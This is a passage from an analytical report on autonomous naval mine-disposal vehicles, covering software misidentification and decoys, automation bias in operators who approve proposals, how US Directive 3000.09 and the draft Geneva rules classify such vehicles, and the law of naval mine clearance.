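Kongsberg trains SITAR to recognize particular types of mine and adds new types through a controlled retraining process. Until SITAR is retrained, an enemy that uses a new casing has an advantage. People rely less on a list of known types. HMS *Gavinton*'s crew, for example, sent a diver because they suspected an unfamiliar type of mine.

Human operators also mistake decoys for mines, and retraining one program can correct every vehicle in a fleet at once. But sharing a program also makes its errors more dangerous, because every vehicle can make the same one. If an enemy lays 100 copies of a new decoy and operators independently mistake 5% of them for mines, the fleet will waste about five rounds. If there is instead a 5% chance that the software misidentifies every copy as a mine, the average is still five rounds, but the fleet will waste either none or 100. The enemy can also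 buy or capture a vehicle and test decoys on it in advance.

#### Errors too rare to find in trials

The worst mistakes, such as firing beside a diver, should almost never happen, so a short trial gives little evidence of how often they do. If a system makes no such mistake in n independent runs, the 95% upper confidence limit on its error rate is roughly 3/n. If all 128 of Raytheon's development Barracudas ran without a serious error, that limit would still be 2.3%. To show with the same confidence that the rate was below one in 10,000, the Navy would need about 30,000 runs without an error.

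Testers can check the software without launching 30,000 vehicles by replaying recorded pictures through it or building artificial scenes that contain a diver or a cable. These tests are inexpensive, but they include only the dangers someone thought of. Supporters of automation can also point out that no navy has published an equivalent error rate for human operators, which is a good reason to measure both but doesn't establish that the machine is safer.

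### Is approving a proposal still independent judgment?

People tend to accept a machine's suggestion without checking it enough, which is called automation bias. In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick gave volunteers a simulated flying task, some with a computer that monitored the instruments and some without. The computer was usually right, but when it failed to point out an event, the people using it were more likely to miss the event than those without it. Some also followed its wrong advice even though other instruments they knew to be reliable contradicted it.

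Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, reviewed this research and found the bias in experts as well as beginners. Training and instructions did not reliably prevent it. They also found that people monitor a machine less carefully when they have several tasks at once. None of this was about mines, but it applies readily to an operator who has to judge a picture while watching five vehicles. However, automatic steering could let an operator with only one vehicle give more attention to the picture.

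The effect could be large even if most approvals were careful. Take the 80 harmless objects that the software flagged in the example channel, and an operator who wrongly approves 5% of those actually examined:

| Proposals accepted without checking | Harmless objects approved |
|---|---|
| None | 4 |
| 10% | 12 |
| 30% | 27 |
| All | 80 |

The number of mines approved would rise only from 5.9 to 6, so a commander who counted destroyed mines would see no sign that the operator had stopped looking.

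Even the first row is probably optimistic, because it assumes that the operator's errors are unrelated to the software's. The harmless objects that software misclassifies as mines are often the ones that look most like mines. If the operator wrongly approved 25% of those, 20 would get through. The operator and the software also rely on the same camera, looking through the same silt from the same angle, so an operator who agrees with the software may only be repeating its error. Taking another image from a different side would help more than having the operator review the first one.

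The operator could name the object before the screen showed the software's label, so that the label could not influence the operator's first answer. The crew could then look again whenever the two labels differed, although this procedure would take longer. In exercises, instructors could insert known harmless objects into the stream of proposals and count how many the operator approved. Airports similarly insert images of fictional weapons into X-ray pictures of luggage.

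The operator also needs a realistic chance to refuse. An operator with 30 seconds, one compressed picture and a commander waiting for the channel can press "approve" without forming an opinion about the object. If the operator can ask for another view, and answer "I can't tell" without justifying the delay, the approval is much closer to the judgment of an operator who has the live picture and the firing control.

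## How weapons policy and law apply

US weapons policy doesn't always require an operator to approve a shot. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) notes that the policy does not prohibit lethal autonomous weapons, contrary to a number of news reports. The policy sorts weapons by who selects the target. Weapons that select their own targets usually need approval from senior officials before the military can develop or field them.

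The Department of Defense sets out its policy in *DoD Directive 3000.09 Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). Scharre (2023) led the working group that drafted the original directive. The Pentagon issued it in 2012 and made the first major update in January 2023.

### Where the directive draws the line

Under the directive, a weapon system is autonomous if, once activated, it can "select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator", even when an operator supervises it and can stop it. A semi-autonomous weapon system is meant to attack only "individual targets or specific target groups" that an operator has chosen.

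Under the directive, a semi-autonomous weapon may by itself find, track and identify potential targets, suggest them to an operator, choose when to fire and home in on the target, as long as the operator keeps control of the decision to select it. Of the three human acts in mine disposal, the directive therefore requires a human only for the decision to destroy a particular object. Software could label the object and the vehicle could set off its own charge without making the system autonomous.

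The directive's exclusions include unarmed platforms, "munitions manually guided by the operator", mines, and systems that are not weapon systems. The exclusion for mines applies only to mines themselves, so a disposal vehicle is not exempt just because it targets them.

### Three vehicles under the 2023 wording

#### A SeaFox on its cable

The directive gives wire-guided munitions as an example of manually guided ones. A SeaFox that an operator steers to the mine by hand fits that description well, even though its cable is glass fibre, so the directive would not apply to it.

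The cable alone does not exclude SeaFox from the directive, because the exclusion depends on manual guidance. A strict reader might say that an operator who lets SeaFox travel to the object automatically is no longer guiding it manually. SeaFox would then count as semi-autonomous, since the operator still chooses the object from the camera picture. It would not need senior review either way, but as a semi-autonomous weapon it would have to meet the directive's standards for testing, training and the design of the controls.

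A charge-laying vehicle fits the exclusion less clearly because it is a recoverable platform, not a munition. But a pilot steers it and a person sends the firing signal, so it has hardly any autonomous functions for the directive to regulate.

#### A vehicle that waits for approval

A vehicle that finds and labels a mine by itself, then waits for a person to approve destroying that particular object, is also semi-autonomous. It needs no senior review unless it also has a mode in which the Navy intends it to work as an autonomous weapon. In that case, it needs the review even if crews expect to use the approval mode nearly every time.

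Vatn's SIGURD offers a "fully autonomous" mode. If operators confirm each target before the vehicle sets off, the mode is semi-autonomous under the directive, despite its name. If software can confirm targets instead, the US Navy would need senior approval before fielding a SIGURD with that mode.

The directive requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Congressional Research Service (2026) explains that this does not mean a human in the loop, so a person need not approve each target. The Navy required more human control than the directive does in its 2026 mine-clearing competition, where a person had to authorize each shot.

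#### A vehicle that fires by itself

When an officer approves in advance the destruction of any moored mine of a known type in a marked area until 18:00, the officer has not chosen a particular mine. Under the directive, a type of target does not count as a "specific target group". The vehicle therefore selects its own targets and is autonomous, which makes this the clearest case for senior review.

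If the officer instead gives the vehicle a list of plotted contacts, an operator has selected each target, and the vehicle resembles the "fire and forget" weapons that the directive classes as semi-autonomous. Crews using those weapons must follow procedures that maximize the chance that the seeker will find only the selected targets.

That condition is hard to meet on a cluttered seabed. The chance that a harmless object lies within 20 metres of the plotted point may be about 1.5% for one shot. Over 20 shots, there is about a one-in-four chance that at least one will have such an object nearby, which the vehicle could attack by mistake. The risk would be much higher if an enemy put barrels beside the mines.

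The operator also doesn't have to know what the selected object is. An officer could list sonar contacts that nobody has seen on camera, and a vehicle that destroyed them without communicating with the operator again would still count as semi-autonomous. The directive's categories are therefore a poor indicator of how carefully anyone has examined the targets.

A veto arrangement, in which the vehicle fires unless an officer stops it, is also autonomous, but it might be exempt from the review. The directive exempts supervised weapons that attack objects to defend crewed ships against sudden or massed attacks, or to defend uncrewed craft. A mine on the seabed is not much like a sudden attack, but the exemption for uncrewed craft does not require the attack to be sudden or massed. A programme office could therefore argue that a vehicle launched from an uncrewed boat protects that boat from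 mines. The argument would be weak if the real purpose was to open a channel for tankers.

| Vehicle | Category under the 2023 directive | Senior review? |
|---|---|---|
| SeaFox steered by hand | Outside the directive | No |
| SeaFox that homes automatically, with an operator choosing the object | Probably semi-autonomous | No |
| Vehicle that can fire only at an object a person has approved | Semi-autonomous | No |
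| The same vehicle with an added mode in which software chooses the mine | Autonomous | Yes |
| Vehicle that fires unless an officer vetoes the shot | Autonomous, supervised | Yes, unless a defensive exemption applies |
| Vehicle that fires by itself at contacts on an officer's list | Semi-autonomous if it can find the right objects | No |
| Vehicle that fires by itself at any mine of a given type in an area | Autonomous | Yes |

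### What senior review involves

Three officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development and again before it enters service. The Under Secretary for Policy and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part both times. The third official is the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering before development and the Under Secretary for Acquisition and Sustainment before fielding. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the process in cases of urgent military need, and a mined strait might well qualify.

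The reviewers check, among other things, that the weapon will finish its attack within the time and area the commander intended. If it can't, it must stop or get more input from an operator. A disposal vehicle that has lost contact can only stop, so its designers would need to set an expiry time and a firm boundary for it. The reviewers also consider the risk to anything other than the target, which for a mine-disposal vehicle would include divers, cables and other navies' vehicles.

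The directive sets no maximum error rate. It requires realistic tests against an enemy who adapts, and it lists decoys and poor communications among the possible causes of failure. The three officials would have to decide how many test runs among barrels and dummy divers are enough.

Outsiders know little about how the review process works in practice. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) quotes a Pentagon spokesperson who said in March 2019 that no weapon had yet needed the review. Congress has since required the Pentagon to tell the defence committees about any change to the directive within 30 days, and to report every year until the end of 2029 on the lethal autonomous weapons it has approved and deployed, according to the Congressional Research Service.

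Once a semi-autonomous weapon is in service, regional commanders may not modify it or use it as an autonomous one without the same approval. If a vehicle had a hidden automatic mode, the commander of a clearance operation in the Strait of Hormuz would need that approval to switch it on, even if the radio links were poor.

### The order to rewrite the directive

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), signed on 5 June, ordered an update of Directive 3000.09 within 90 days, by 3 September, and a review every year after that. In mid-August, the renamed Department of War's official list, *DoW Issuances*, still showed the version of 25 January 2023. No replacement appears to have become public by early December, so the 2023 wording is the latest that anyone outside can apply. The Pentagon may have missed the deadline, or it may have issued a text without releasing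 it, since the notice to Congress need not be public.

It is unclear whether a new version of the policy would be looser or stricter. The memorandum tells agencies to speed up their use of AI by "eliminating unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", and DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* describes it as reversing several Biden administration oversight requirements. But the memorandum also requires AI systems to be reliable and controllable, which it defines for controllability as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action. A disposal vehicle hunting mines out of contact with its ship would have trouble meeting that definition unless the Pentagon accepts limits set in advance as control.

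A week after the order, Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator from Arizona, objected to the pace in a letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, warning that weaker safeguards or hurried reviews could lead to attacks on American troops, allies and civilians. Other countries might then restrict American use of their bases or airspace, which would give an enemy a reason to trick a badly tested weapon into causing an incident. Gallego asked Hegseth six questions about friendly fire, enemy manipulation, harm to civilians, and whether the United States briefs allies on autonomous weapons in their territory.

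These concerns also apply to mine clearance, because the sea around a mine may not be empty. Friendly fire could mean a charge exploding beside an allied diver. An enemy could also lay a decoy against a cable that a neighbouring country depends on, so that a vehicle blows up both. But Gallego wrote the letter before there was a draft to read, and so was arguing against haste rather than against any particular change.

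Keeping the old text would not guarantee that programmes follow it. The 2023 directive requires weapons to comply with the Pentagon's ethical principles for AI, but officials said in an October report by the congressional watchdog that AI projects, including weapons, don't always adhere closely to the department's guidelines (Eisner, 2026, *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*). Congress may also add its own rules. A Senate panel has approved some, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*.

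### Two proposals for better definitions

*Defining Autonomy*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, argues that the Pentagon pays too much attention to the munition, because in modern warfare software may combine the sensor data, choose the targets and assign a weapon to each. CSIS wants the definition of an autonomous weapon to cover any agent that can select and engage targets without a person, whether it is inside a munition or runs on a computer elsewhere.

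Mine clearance could easily produce such a case. A program on an uncrewed boat might sort sonar contacts into mines and clutter, then send a simple neutralizer to each mine. The neutralizer goes where the program sends it, so neither it nor an operator has selected the target. A lawyer could reach the sensible answer under the existing text by treating the boat, the program and the neutralizers as one weapon system, but CSIS's wording would remove the doubt.

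CSIS goes too far when it adds that the directive should cover any agent whose actions can lead to destruction. Read literally, this wording could cover a program that only ranks contacts for a sonar operator. Such broad coverage might also slow the experiments that CSIS wants the military to start now.

Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* favours smaller changes, above all to the term "specific target group". In its example, a swarm of drones is sent against a particular formation of tanks, but the tanks scatter before the drones arrive. It is unclear whether the drones may then hunt the tanks one by one under the original order.

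Bottom and moored mines don't scatter, but a minefield raises the same difficulty. If a patrol aircraft watches a boat drop six mines in a line, an officer could reasonably select those six as a group, even if their positions are only roughly known. Selecting "all the mines in the channel" is different, because nobody knows how many there are or whether some are left over from an earlier war. A revised directive could settle this by requiring the operator to know the number and approximate position of the targets in a group.

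Just Security also points out that some weapons can attack without approval but count as semi-autonomous because the military has chosen to use them that way. The 2023 directive refers to modes in which a weapon is "intended" to act autonomously, so an unused capability might not trigger a review. Whether a disposal vehicle is reviewed could then depend largely on a software setting. A rule based on what the vehicle can do would be safer, but the same few officials would have to review more weapons.

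### The draft rules in Geneva

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty that restricts specific types of weapons. A group of government experts in Geneva has been drafting elements of a possible agreement. Its drafts from 2024 and 2025 describe a lethal autonomous weapon system, in essence, as a combination of weapons and technology that can identify, select and engage a target without human intervention in those tasks.

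A vehicle that waits for a person to approve the destruction of each mine would fall outside that description. One that finds and destroys mines by itself would probably fall within it, because a target can be an object as well as a person. The best argument for excluding it rests on the word "lethal", since a mine-disposal charge is meant to destroy equipment and its designers hope that nobody is nearby. But countries have disagreed about whether "lethal" should limit the rules at all, and an anti-tank weapon is also designed to destroy equipment.

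Even if the elements covered mine disposal, they would be unlikely to ban it. The drafts would prohibit weapons that nobody can use in compliance with the law of war, and place conditions on the rest. Those conditions include human judgment and control suited to the circumstances, with limits on the types of target, the area and the duration of an attack. An order to destroy only moored mines of one type, in a marked box, until 18:00, already sets such limits. A navy would still have to show that the vehicle could stay within them.

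In 2021 the International Committee of the Red Cross, which promotes the law of war, recommended banning unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that target people, and regulating others. A predictable vehicle that attacked only mines would fall into the regulated group.

None of this is binding. In November 2026, the treaty's review conference agreed to continue the discussions until 2028, without a mandate to negotiate binding rules. Before the conference, more than 120 countries had supported a binding instrument, with Austria, Brazil and Mexico among the most active. In September 2025, a group of 42 countries declared the draft ready to serve as a basis for negotiations. The UN Secretary-General had wanted a treaty by 2026. The United States and Russia have long argued that existing law is adequate, and India has called a treaty premature. The convention works by consensus, so a few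 opponents can prevent negotiations that most members want.

### The duty to remove mines

The main treaty on naval mines, Hague Convention VIII of 1907, regulates automatic contact mines, and many lawyers apply its principles to influence mines too. When a war ends, each country must do its "utmost" to remove the mines it laid. If it laid anchored mines off an enemy's coast, it must tell the enemy where they are, and each country must then clear its own waters as soon as possible.

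The convention's duty to remove mines begins only at the close of the war, so it doesn't oblige anyone to clear a shipping lane in the Strait of Hormuz while fighting continues. The convention also applies only if every country in the war is a party to it. Iran signed but did not ratify it, so any duty on Iran to remove its mines would have to come from customary law, the rules that bind countries through general practice.

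Legal and naval experts wrote the San Remo Manual of 1994 to update the law of naval warfare. The manual is influential but is not a treaty. It repeats the duty to remove mines and adds that former enemies should try to agree to share information and, where appropriate, clear mines together.

Under the manual, a neutral country also does not breach its neutrality by clearing mines that someone else laid unlawfully. That rule would be useful to Britain and France, whose planned mission to Hormuz could otherwise look like help for one side. A country at war may not mine neutral waters, or obstruct passage through an international strait without providing a safe and convenient alternative. Iran's own statement that it had mined Omani waters therefore strongly supports the case for neutral clearance, if Oman was neutral. The manual gives no equivalent protection to a neutral country that clears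 a lawful minefield.

Permission to clear a mine does not include permission to enter another country's waters. In October 1946, mines in the Corfu Channel badly damaged two British destroyers and killed more than 40 sailors. Three weeks later, the Royal Navy swept the channel inside Albanian waters without Albania's consent. The International Court of Justice held Albania responsible for failing to warn the ships, but it also ruled that the British sweep had violated Albanian sovereignty and that Britain's wish to collect the mines as evidence did not excuse it. Sending a disposal vehicle into another country's waters from just outside them would raise the same problem as sending a ship.

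These rules determine who must clear mines and where they may do it. They don't specify who must approve the destruction of each mine or distinguish between a diver, a SeaFox and a vehicle that fires by itself. After a war, there is a persuasive argument for automation: a country doing its utmost should use whatever clears mines fastest, because a faster method may save civilian sailors. However, a country doesn't meet its duty if it destroys cables along with the mines.

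### Legal review of a new vehicle

Before adopting a new weapon, a party to the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions must determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. Britain, France and Germany are parties. The United States is not, but Directive 3000.09 requires a legal review when the military buys or modifies an autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon. A software update that removed the approval step from an existing vehicle would presumably count as a modification.

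A reviewer would have little difficulty with the intended target, because an enemy mine is clearly a military object. Predicting the harm to everything else would be harder. Besides a score for recognizing mines, the reviewer would need to know how often the vehicle mistakes a pipe or an air cylinder for a mine in waters similar to those where the navy plans to use it.

### Whether mine disposal is weapon use

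All these rules assume that a disposal vehicle is a weapon, but one can reasonably argue that it isn't. The crew uses it to remove a danger, much as a bomb-disposal team does on land. The mines in the Fehmarn Belt were left over from a war that had ended 74 years earlier, and destroying them was not an act of war against Britain. If disposal is a safety task, a navy could treat an automatic vehicle as demolition equipment, under ordinary explosives rules and without a special policy on autonomous weapons.

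The opposite view is based on what the vehicle does, which is carry an explosive charge to a military object and destroy it. Off Misrata in 2011, the object was part of an enemy's blockade, and removing it helped one side's operations. A one-shot neutralizer could also damage a pipeline or a small boat, whatever its maker designed it for. The armed vehicle found beside Nord Stream stopped the flow of gas in one line, although it did not explode.

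In 2015, the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, published a paper on weapons and increasing autonomy at sea that helps clarify the dispute but doesn't settle it. It highlighted the difficulty of communicating underwater, which encourages designers to let vehicles act alone. That pressure is the same whether a navy calls its vehicle a weapon or a tool. If the label alone decided which rules applied, a programme that wanted to avoid a review would have a reason to call its vehicle a tool.

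The ethicists Robert Sparrow and George Lucas asked in 2016 whether armed uncrewed craft are better understood as vessels or as weapons. A one-shot neutralizer seems closer to a weapon, since it resembles a small, slow torpedo and is destroyed in its own attack. A PAP, which lays a charge and returns, is closer to a vessel. But its charge is just as dangerous to a diver, so this distinction can't be used to determine how much human control disposal needs.

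Which rules fit best depends on the setting. Destroying an enemy's mine during a war is a use of force against that enemy's equipment, so it makes sense to apply weapons policy. Clearing old mines in peacetime is closer to public safety work, and police, environmental and explosives rules fit it better. However, a navy would probably buy one vehicle for both jobs and would have to test it for the more demanding one. The US Navy has described Barracuda in slides as "semi-autonomous", the directive's term for a category of weapon, which suggests that the Navy does not plan to treat it only as demolition equipment.
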